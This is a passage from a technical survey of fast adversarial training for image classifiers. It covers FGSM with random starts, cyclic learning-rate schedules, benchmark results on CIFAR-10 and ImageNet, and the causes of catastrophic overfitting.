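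| Start | Step | Resulting change | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15 or −0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 0 or 0.30 | 34.6 ± 36.1 |
| +0.15 or −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 or 0.30 | 26.5 ± 32.5 |
| Uniform, −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 72.9 ± 10.4 |
| Uniform, −0.3 to 0.3 (FGSM-RS) | 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 | 86.2 ± 0.8 |

The uniform start made a larger difference than the full step, which helped only when the two were combined. R+FGSM was also very unreliable. Its standard deviation was as large as its mean, which implies that some runs produced a fairly robust network and others produced almost no robustness.

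### How the step size changes the perturbation

The step size α determines how much of the budget the attack uses on average. Take one pixel value with start $u$, and suppose the gradient there is positive (the negative case is its mirror image) and its sign does not depend on $u$. After the step and the clip, the change is

$$\delta = \min(u + \alpha,\ \varepsilon)$$

For α between ε and 2ε, this is never negative, so δ is also the size of the change. It falls short of ε only if the start lies below $\varepsilon - \alpha$. Since $u$ is uniform over a range of length $2\varepsilon$, that happens with probability $(2\varepsilon - \alpha)/2\varepsilon$. The shortfall is then spread evenly between 0 and $2\varepsilon - \alpha$, with an average of $(2\varepsilon - \alpha)/2$. Multiplying the two and subtracting from ε gives the mean absolute change:

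$$\mathbb{E}\,|\delta| = \varepsilon - \frac{(2\varepsilon - \alpha)^2}{4\varepsilon}$$

In units of 1/255, with ε = 8:

- α = 8 gives 8 − 64/32 = 6.
- α = 10 gives 8 − 36/32 = 6.875.
- α = 16 gives 8 − 0 = 8.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, derived a similar formula for the root mean square, which gives more weight to large changes:

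$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{1}{6\varepsilon}\alpha^3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2}$$

| Step α (in 255ths) | Smallest change | Values at the full budget | Mean change | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 62.5% | 6.875 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 8 | 100% | 8 | 8 |

Against a linear model, the damage is proportional to the mean change, so α = 10 achieves 86% of the worst case and α = 8 achieves 75%, while R+FGSM would achieve 50%. At α = 16, the step can reach the far edge of the budget from any starting point. Every value then changes by exactly 8, as in plain FGSM, and the random start affects only where the attack measures the gradient.

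### The 2020 results on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues tested these variants with a PreAct ResNet-18, a network of about 11 million parameters, on one desktop graphics card. All runs used a cyclic learning rate and mixed-precision arithmetic, two general ways to speed up training. They attacked the trained networks using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts at a budget of 8/255, and averaged the results over three seeds.

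| Training | Step α | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
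| Free, m = 8 | 8/255 | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

These figures date from 2020. Pan and Yao (2026) have since reimplemented more than twenty fast methods in *FastAT Benchmark* and measured them all under a single training setup, which differs from the one used here.

Changing only the starting perturbation raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked almost as well as starting from a random one, which supports the suspicion about why free training succeeds. Both zeros in the table come from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse during training after which the network still resists FGSM but fails against almost every multi-step attack. Clean accuracy can't be used to detect the collapse, since the two networks that collapsed are among the most accurate on unaltered images.

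The recommended step size is close to the size at which training collapses. When Wong and colleagues varied α from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy improved up to 10/255, but steps larger than 11/255 led to collapse. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a newer fast method, still lists 10/255 as the recommended value for FGSM-RS.

The training times are nearly proportional to the number of passes through the dataset. FGSM-RS ran for 30 epochs with two passes per batch, PGD-7 for 40 epochs with eight, and free training for 96 epochs with one (counting each repetition as an epoch). That makes 60, 320 and 96 passes, at 12 to 13 seconds each. Free training had the shortest epochs, but it needed so many more of them that it took longer than FGSM-RS, and its clean accuracy was five points lower.

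### What the random start contributes

Wong and colleagues' explanation was that training examples need to cover the whole perturbation budget. With a zero start, every pixel value changes by exactly ε, and with R+FGSM, by 0 or ε, so the network never trains on changes of any size in between.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD-10 training as usual, but setting every entry of the perturbation to +ε or −ε before updating the weights. The resulting networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so intermediate values are evidently unnecessary if the attack is good enough.

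A random start with α = 10/255 produces perturbations with a root mean square of about 7/255, so they then trained with plain FGSM, which has no random start, using a step of 7/255. Over five seeds, with each run stopped before any collapse, this gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255. They concluded that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller.

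Perturbation size explains the CIFAR-10 results well, including the failure at α = 16/255, where the perturbation is as large as in plain FGSM. It is probably not the whole explanation, though, because it fits the MNIST results less well. By a similar calculation, R+FGSM perturbations on MNIST have a root mean square of about 0.21, compared with 0.24 for FGSM-RS, yet R+FGSM did far worse.

### Is it "as effective" as PGD training?

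In their abstract, Wong and colleagues describe FGSM training with a random start (FGSM-RS) as "as effective as PGD-based training". Their table does not quite support this. The 46.06% for FGSM-RS is close to the 45.8% published by Mądry and colleagues, but that earlier figure is for a different network and a weaker attack, with 20 steps and no restarts. PGD-7 training with the same network and accelerations reached 50.69%, which is 4.6 points higher, or about 460 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images.

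Chance does not explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found almost the same gap over five seeds, with robust accuracy of 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 50.48% for PGD-10, and standard deviations of about 0.2 points. FGSM-RS was 1.4 points more accurate on unaltered images, so a different balance between clean and robust accuracy might explain a little of the gap.

The evidence for the claim is strongest on MNIST. Wong and colleagues trained small networks, with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units, for a budget of 0.3. At that budget, accuracy under PGD was 88.77% with FGSM-RS and 89.90% with PGD training. They also used an exact verification method, which proves for each image whether any change within the budget can cause an error. At a smaller budget of 0.1, it verified that 96.8% of images were robust with FGSM-RS and 96.7% with PGD training. These figures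 do not depend on the strength of an attack, so the robustness is real on this easy task. Verification took too long at 0.3 and for networks trained on larger datasets.

FGSM-RS does worse at larger perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it worked up to 9/255, just above the usual test budget of 8/255, but its robust accuracy collapsed to 0% at 10/255. At 16/255, stopping training early avoided the collapse, but robust accuracy was still only 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

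In *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) called the claims for FGSM training misleading. In their experiments, FGSM-RS often produced networks that resisted PGD but had no robustness against a gradient-free attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. They also found the method sensitive to the step size and the architecture. Their results may not apply to the ResNet-18 above, because they used other networks, a step size of 1.2 times the perturbation budget, and cross-validation that left less data for training.

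Wong and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 model seems less affected by the problem. Croce and Hein ran stronger attacks on it, which lowered its accuracy to between 43% and 44%, a few points below the original figure but well above zero.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM-RS gave about nine-tenths of the robust accuracy of PGD-7 training in less than a fifth of the time. That is a good trade-off when computation is limited, but it does not make FGSM-RS as effective as PGD-7 training.

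Mądry and colleagues' original training code took 4,966 minutes on Wong and colleagues' hardware, about 400 times as long as FGSM-RS. Most of that difference came from the accelerations and the smaller network, which cut PGD-7 training to 68.8 minutes, a factor of 72. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM-RS made training a further 5.7 times faster.

### ImageNet

ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, and before 2019 robust training on it had required clusters of 50 or more graphics cards. Shafahi and colleagues' free method needed four cards and about two days. Wong and colleagues repeated the free training on their own four cards and compared it with FGSM-RS. They trained a ResNet-50 with each method and again tested the models against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

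| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2/255 | 60.90 | 43.43 | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.37 | 43.28 | 52.2 |
| FGSM-RS | 4/255 | 55.45 | 30.18 | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.42 | 31.08 | 52.2 |

FGSM-RS reached similar robust accuracy to free training in less than a quarter of the time, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower. Part of the saving came from mixed-precision arithmetic and from starting training on smaller images. Mixed precision alone would have cut free training's time to 38.8 hours. When Wong and colleagues gave free training the same accelerations and the same amount of computation as FGSM-RS, it reached 27.8% robust accuracy at the larger perturbation budget, somewhat less than FGSM-RS. However, they had not tuned the settings for free training, and they warned against concluding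 that the accelerations do not suit it.

The ImageNet comparison for FGSM-RS does not include multi-step training, but Shafahi and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 with 2-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. It reached 64.1% clean accuracy and 36.4% under 50-step PGD, after 174 hours of training. Their free-trained network reached 60.2% and 31.9% in 50 hours. FGSM-RS is about six points below the 2-step network in robust accuracy and almost nine points below it in clean accuracy. The training recipes differ in many ways, so the single-step attack does not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that one step is as good as several on a difficult dataset.

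Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed their own gap by using a larger network. With free training, a ResNet-152 reached 36.0% robust accuracy. It took 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50, but still less time than 2-step PGD had needed. This is reasonable on a workstation, but on a small device the larger network would also use more memory and energy for every image it classifies.

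## Cyclic learning rates and short training

A single-step attack shortens each epoch, and the cyclic learning rate that Wong and colleagues combined with it reduces the number of epochs. On CIFAR-10, the schedule probably saved more time than the single-step attack did. However, such short training can end before catastrophic overfitting occurs, which makes FGSM-RS look more stable than it is.

### How a cyclic schedule works

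The learning rate $\eta$ determines how far each update moves the weights against the gradient of the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

A conventional schedule keeps the learning rate at about 0.1 until accuracy stops improving, divides it by ten, and repeats this two or three times. A cyclic schedule raises the rate linearly from a minimum to a maximum and then lowers it again. *Super-Convergence* (Smith and Topin, 2017) recommends a version called "1cycle", which does this only once. The cycle ends a little before training does, and the rate then falls several orders of magnitude below its starting value.

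A range test sets the peak learning rate. In this trial run, the rate rises steadily from near zero, and accuracy improves at first, then drops once the rate is too high. The rate with the best accuracy becomes the peak, and a third or a quarter of it becomes the minimum. For a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed high up to a rate of 3.0, thirty times the conventional value.

With a peak learning rate of 3.0, this network reached 92.4% accuracy after 10,000 weight updates, compared with 91.2% after 80,000 updates on a conventional schedule. A wide residual network reached 91.9% in 100 epochs, compared with 90.3% in 800. Both networks were trained normally, without adversarial examples.

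Smith and Topin give two reasons why a high peak learning rate shortens training. The first is the shape of the loss surface. Training makes quick progress at the start, when the rate has to be small, and then enters a long, nearly flat valley, where small steps achieve little. A high rate crosses the valley faster, and lowering it at the end lets the weights settle at the bottom.

The second reason is that a high rate acts as regularization, which helps the network do well on images outside its training set. In the range test, the training loss rose while the test loss fell as the rate went from about 0.2 to 2.0. Smith and Topin therefore reduce other forms of regularization. On ImageNet, they had to reduce weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to use such high rates.

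They link this effect to the noise in the gradients, which vary because each batch contains only a few of the training images. A formula they quote from earlier work estimates the noise as

$$g \approx \frac{\eta N}{B(1-m)}$$

for $N$ training images, a batch size of $B$ and a momentum coefficient $m$ (the share of the previous update that carries over into the next). A higher rate has the same effect on the noise as a smaller batch.

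The explanation is incomplete. High learning rates are supposed to lead to wide, flat minima, but the need for a low rate at the end of training suggests a narrow minimum. Smith and Topin say the two still need to be reconciled.

### One schedule in numbers

Wong and colleagues used a simple cyclic schedule in which the learning rate starts at zero, peaks halfway through training, and returns to zero. They tuned the peak to be as high as possible without making the training loss diverge, which gave 0.2 for FGSM-RS and PGD-7 and 0.04 for free training.

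Wong and colleagues used a peak of 0.2 with batches of 128 images, while Smith and Topin, whose peak was 3.0, mostly used batches of 1,000. By the noise formula, and with equal momentum, 0.2 at the smaller batch size corresponds to about 1.6 at the larger one, which is closer to 3.0.

Later studies often place the peak earlier. A common version for 30 epochs raises the rate from 0 to 0.2 over the first 12 and lowers it to 0 over the remaining 18. At epoch $t$, the rate is

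$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases} 0.2\,t/12 & \text{for } t \le 12 \\ 0.2\,(30-t)/18 & \text{for } t > 12 \end{cases}$$

The next table compares it with Wong and colleagues' symmetric schedule for 30 and 15 epochs.

| Epoch | 30 epochs, peak at 12 | 30 epochs, peak at 15 | 15 epochs, peak at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 9 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.160 |
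| 12 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| 15 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.133 | 0.160 | |
| 21 | 0.100 | 0.120 | |
| 24 | 0.067 | 0.080 | |
| 27 | 0.033 | 0.040 | |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | |

The average learning rate is 0.1 in all three cases. A shorter schedule goes through the same rise and fall with fewer updates and doesn't compensate with a higher rate.

### Fewer epochs and fewer passes

Wong and colleagues measured what each change saved by finding the fewest epochs each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared the accelerated versions, which use the cyclic schedule and mixed precision, with the original code for PGD-7 and free training, which they ran on the same hardware.

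| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, accelerated | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, accelerated | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM-RS, accelerated | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

For PGD-7, the number of epochs fell by a factor of 20 and the time per epoch by a factor of 14. The first factor somewhat overstates the effect of the schedule, because nobody had checked how few epochs the original code needed. The second factor combines the effects of mixed precision, a different network and different code.

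Switching from accelerated PGD-7 to FGSM-RS made each epoch 4.1 times faster, close to the factor of 4 expected from cutting the passes per batch from eight to two. But FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs instead of 10, so total time fell only by a factor of 2.8. The factor of 5.7 given earlier comes from longer runs, in which PGD-7 also ended up more robust. For a modest target like 45%, multi-step training on a cyclic schedule is already fairly fast.

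Free training gained the least from the schedule and took as long as PGD-7.

Mixed precision means doing most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Wong and colleagues isolated its effect only on ImageNet, where it shortened FGSM-RS training from 14.6 to 12.1 hours (17%). If the gain on CIFAR-10 was similar, mixed precision explains only a small part of the 14-fold difference in time per epoch.

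Starting with smaller images saved more time on ImageNet. In single precision, each of the first six epochs took 23 minutes and each of the last three took 114. If all 15 epochs had taken as long as the last three, training would have lasted 28.6 hours instead of 14.6.

### Short runs can end before the collapse

Wong and colleagues warned that some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs make catastrophic overfitting more likely. Park and Lee (2021) used FGSM-RS as a baseline in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*. They reproduced its published robust accuracy in the original setting, but the network overfit catastrophically when they increased training to 30 epochs.

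Park and Lee's main comparison used a Wide ResNet 28-10, which is much larger than the ResNet-18, and the 30-epoch schedule in which the learning rate peaks at epoch 12. Under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, FGSM-RS kept 3.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes and only 500 training images in each. PGD-7 reached 51.6% and 29.6% on the same schedule, so the schedule alone does not make adversarial training fail. Park and Lee also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that FGSM-RS collapses on a conventional schedule that lowers the learning rate in steps.

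Thirty epochs is not a fixed limit, since Wong and colleagues' own 30-epoch runs with the ResNet-18 did not collapse. The larger network or the earlier learning-rate peak may explain the difference.

In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) doubled the training length again, to 60 epochs. They trained the same type of ResNet-18 on a cyclic schedule, with the same peak rate (0.2), batch size (128) and attack step (1.25 times the budget) as Wong and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255; PGD-50 again uses ten restarts. It includes Kim and colleagues' method, which adjusts the size of the perturbation, and a version of Wang and colleagues' own method, which alternates between epochs with no attack, a single-step attack and a multi-step attack.

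| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 FGSM | CIFAR-10 PGD-50 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 FGSM | CIFAR-100 PGD-50 | Minutes (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 93.2 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 70.1 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 121 |
| FGSM-RS | 78.6 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 60.1 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 123 |
| Kim and colleagues | 90.1 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 132 |
| Multi-stage | 87.4 | 55.1 | 44.5 | 63.7 | 29.6 | 23.1 | 123 |
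| PGD-2 | 87.7 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 62.1 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 179 |
| PGD-7 | 84.8 | 58.0 | 49.0 | 58.9 | 30.6 | 25.7 | 464 |

FGSM-RS reached 46% robust accuracy in Wong and colleagues' 30-epoch run but zero in another group's 60-epoch run with almost the same settings. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups used different code and only Wong and colleagues mention mixed precision. The robust accuracy of Kim and colleagues' method collapsed on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues suspect that more classes and fewer images per class make a collapse more likely, and they recommend testing for it on CIFAR-100.

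FGSM-RS also collapsed when trained for 200 epochs on a stepped schedule, with 0.07% accuracy under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, so the collapse isn't specific to cyclic schedules. PGD-7 did not collapse, but it reached only 39.0%, ten points less than on the 60-epoch cyclic schedule, and took over three times as long. Longer training can thus waste time even with a stronger attack, although this test changed the shape of the schedule as well as its length.

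The timing of the collapse also suggests that short runs may avoid it by ending early. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, it occurred around epoch 13 in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), and at epoch 19 of Wang and colleagues' 60-epoch run. Wong and colleagues stopped one version of their 30-epoch run when they detected a collapse, after 7.9 of the usual 12.4 minutes, or at roughly epoch 19. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found it at epochs 19 to 21 of 100. The total length varied from 30 to 100 epochs, but the collapse came at about the same point, and a 15-epoch run would be over before most of these dates. (FGSM-RS may collapse at a different time, and a shorter schedule also reaches its peak rate sooner.)

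### Longer runs in recent benchmarks

Pan's results come from the protocol of the *FastAT Benchmark*, which trains for 100 epochs on a one-cycle schedule. After every epoch, the benchmark tests the network's accuracy under 10-step PGD on separate validation images, and it keeps the best version. A network that collapses later in training can therefore still get a good score. This may explain why FGSM-RS has 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark's published results, despite the collapse at 60 epochs.

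Plain FGSM scores 37.3% in the benchmark, although it collapsed around epoch 20 in all three of Pan's runs. The FGSM-RS score has a standard deviation of 5.3 points across random seeds, compared with 0.1 for multi-step PGD training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that its own single-step method, which does not use a random start, also collapsed under the same protocol, on CIFAR-100 at one setting. The collapse came late in training, after the epoch from which the benchmark took its score.

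Keeping the most robust version of the network from training is a sensible way to get a usable network, but that version's robustness doesn't show whether training was stable. Finding that version also requires a multi-step attack on the validation images after every epoch.

The small number of runs is another reason for caution. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. Wong and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results are based on three runs, for which the same calculation gives 63%. Chance also has a large effect on whether a single run collapses. When Pan added measurements during training, which changed the sequence of random numbers, different seeds collapsed.

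### Which savings a small device can use

Training for fewer epochs does not require special hardware. In the earlier Jetson example, halving the number of epochs would reduce the time and energy FGSM-RS uses to those of the original ordinary training.

Some evidence suggests that small networks benefit too, though it comes only from ordinary training. Smith and Topin trained LeNet, a three-layer network, on MNIST to 99.3% accuracy in 12 epochs, compared with 99.0% in 85 epochs on the usual schedule. On CIFAR-10, the cyclic schedule raised accuracy by 1.8 points for a 20-layer residual network and by 1.1 points for a 110-layer one. The advantage was larger with less data, and data is often limited on a device. With only 10,000 training images, the 56-layer network reached 80.6% on the cyclic schedule and 71.4% on the conventional one.

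Developers have to find the peak learning rate again for each network. Schwinn and colleagues found it with range tests of a few epochs, including for a small network with two convolutional layers. If a network will be trained on an edge device, a developer could run the range test on a workstation beforehand.

Mixed precision is less likely to save time. Wong and colleagues say it shortens training when the graphics card has tensor cores, units built for fast 16-bit arithmetic. A processor without them may not train any faster, but it can still save memory, since a 16-bit number takes half the space of a 32-bit one. For MobileNetV2 at a batch size of 16, this could reduce the memory needed from 1 GB to little more than 0.5 GB. On a device short of memory, that saving may matter more than speed.

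Edge devices mostly lack the memory for large batches. Smith and Topin split batches of 1,000 images across eight graphics cards and found that larger batches worked slightly better. Even Wong and colleagues' batches of 128 would need several gigabytes with MobileNetV2. For a batch of 8, the noise formula gives a peak learning rate of about 0.0125, compared with 0.2 for 128. Each epoch would then contain 16 times as many updates at a sixteenth of the rate, so the network might not need more epochs. This is untested for adversarial training, and batch normalization could cause problems because it would estimate its statistics from only eight images.

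Starting with smaller images would save computation on any device, but it would not lower peak memory, since the last epochs use full-sized images.

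## Why single-step training can suddenly lose its robustness

A short training schedule can end before catastrophic overfitting begins, but it does not remove the cause. Researchers largely agree that the collapse happens as Tramèr and colleagues described, with the loss becoming so sharply curved that FGSM produces weak examples. They disagree about what triggers the change and why it is so abrupt.

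### What the training log shows

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Until around epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack was nearly as damaging as the multi-step one. Test accuracy under PGD then fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

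Pan saved the weights every 100 batches during the same kind of training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In a run with more frequent saves, the steep part of the fall took only 75 batches.

A training loop that monitors only FGSM accuracy therefore records the collapse as a sudden improvement. The training loss doesn't reveal the collapse either, because it is computed on examples from the same attack. If the loop keeps the version of the network with the highest FGSM accuracy, it will keep a collapsed one.

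In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives the networks' final accuracies in percent. The PGD-50 attack used ten restarts.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 |
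| CIFAR-10 | PGD-2 | 86.6 | 49.7 | 36.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | FGSM-RS | 26.2 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD-2 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 10.3 |

Both collapsed networks were again more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered images, which is a useful warning sign. Clean accuracy is not a consistent sign, because it was high on CIFAR-10 but 20 points below that of PGD-2 on Tiny ImageNet.

Some faster substitutes for a full PGD test also fail to detect the collapse. In Pan's run, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 was collapsing. Transfer attacks can miss it too. Kim and colleagues' collapsed CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 80.8% of adversarial images computed on an undefended network.

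The direction of the attack signals the collapse earlier than accuracy does. Pan compared the FGSM direction with the PGD direction and found that their cosine similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Measuring once per epoch is too infrequent to show this reliably. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) uses a different multi-step attack, which moves an image far only when the gradients at successive steps agree. With just two steps of this attack, the small distance the images moved revealed the collapse, even though the attack fooled the network on only 16% of them.

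### A loss that rises and falls again

A one-dimensional example shows how a network can withstand the full step but not a smaller one. In it, an attack shifts one image in a two-class problem along the FGSM direction by a distance $t$, measured in 255ths, from 0 to the budget of 8. The network misclassifies the image when the loss exceeds 0.69, because the correct class then has less than half of the probability. The table compares two invented loss curves, a straight one, $0.20 + 0.05t$, and a curved one, $0.20 + 0.8t - 0.1t^2$.

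| Distance $t$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight loss | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Curved loss | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.20 |

FGSM measures the slope at $t = 0$ and goes directly to $t = 8$. With the straight loss, this is the worst point, and the network still gives the correct answer there. With the curved loss, the slope at the start is 0.8, so a straight-line estimate of the loss at $t = 8$ is 6.60, but the actual loss there is 0.20, the same as for the unaltered image. PGD with steps of 2 finds the peak of 1.80 after two steps.

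Single-step training measures the loss only at $t = 8$. By that measure, the curved network is the better of the two, with a loss of 0.20 instead of 0.60, although its worst loss along the line is three times as high. The collapse then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Early in training, the loss is close to linear within the budget, so FGSM finds nearly the worst change and the network gains real robustness.
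2. Further training lowers the loss at the end of the step. It puts no direct limit on the loss at points in between, which can rise.
3. Once the loss bends back down for many images, FGSM produces easy examples. The network is in effect training on unaltered images, and its clean accuracy improves.
4. The attack no longer finds the errors at smaller distances, so training does little to correct them.

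### Gradient alignment

In a real network, the input has thousands of dimensions, and the gradient can change direction as well as size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

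The entries of $\eta$ are drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The value is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, since the gradient is then the same everywhere. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the image gives almost no information about which direction increases the loss a short distance away.

Alignment in their ResNet-18 was 0.85 before training, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch when the network collapsed. They proved that a network with one convolutional layer and random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches. This helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

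The timing alone does not establish that low alignment causes the collapse. A collapsed network's gradients give FGSM poor attack directions, so low alignment could be another description of the collapse. Two interventions provide better evidence.

The smaller one trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters at 10/255, and the network collapsed around epoch 6. One of its filters had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. This filter's output was negative for most image patches, so the ReLU set it to zero. A little random noise pushed nearly half of the outputs above zero, which changed the gradient completely. Removing this filter raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

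In the other intervention, they added a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. Properly tuned, it prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tried, up to 32/255. This is good evidence that keeping the loss locally linear prevents catastrophic overfitting, but weaker evidence that the alignment term itself is needed. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports avoiding the collapse without the term, keeping only the random noise on the images. Training on noisy images may make the loss more linear indirectly, in which case the two results would agree.

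### The random start and larger budgets

Local linearity also explains why smaller perturbations help, as they do in FGSM-RS. For a smooth loss $\ell$, writing $\ell(x)$ for its value at the input $x$, a second-order approximation gives

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla \ell(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives. FGSM uses only the linear term, and the part it ignores grows with the square of the perturbation's length. At the recommended step size, the random start reduces that length from 8 to roughly 7, which lowers the error by about 23%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked that the same pattern holds in ReLU networks, where the loss is not smooth. When they took perturbations with every entry at the full budget and set some entries to zero, the linear estimate became more accurate.

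If this explanation is right, a random start should delay the collapse to larger budgets but not prevent it. On CIFAR-10, the limit before collapse is 9/255 with a random start (FGSM-RS) and 6/255 without one (plain FGSM). The table gives the robust accuracy (in percent) that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported under PGD-50 with ten restarts, averaged over five seeds, for models trained without early stopping. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

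| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| FGSM-RS | 45.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.90 | 0.00 | 43.16 | 18.50 |
| PGD-2 | 48.43 | 9.92 | 47.28 | 14.30 |
| PGD-10 | 50.04 | 33.24 | 52.08 | 38.32 |

A second attack step helps but does not guarantee stability. At the larger budgets, the standard deviations for PGD-2 are 13 to 14 points, about as large as the means, which suggests that training collapsed for some seeds but not others. The 18.50% for free training comes from a different failure, in which all five networks predicted the same class for every image.

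The ImageNet results do not fit this pattern. At 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM did not collapse and was slightly more robust than FGSM-RS. At 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs and finished with 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. If only perturbation size mattered, FGSM-RS should have been safer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the computing resources to repeat these runs with several seeds, so chance may partly explain the results.

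### Errors between the image and the full step

Kim and colleagues looked directly for the curved loss described in the earlier example. They took the images that a network classified correctly both before and after the full FGSM step and tested 100 points along each image's step. Their measure, distortion, is the share of these images that the network misclassifies at one or more of the points.

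In one FGSM-RS run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under 7-step PGD fell sharply. Distortion disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness returned. Shortly after epoch 70, distortion reappeared and robustness collapsed again, both permanently. During this final collapse, the perturbations found by PGD became smaller, and the squared length of the gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value. Networks trained with multi-step attacks never showed distortion.

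Two other papers report the same geometry. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that small perturbations reduce accuracy more than large ones after the collapse, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows a similar band of errors in an FGSM-trained network.

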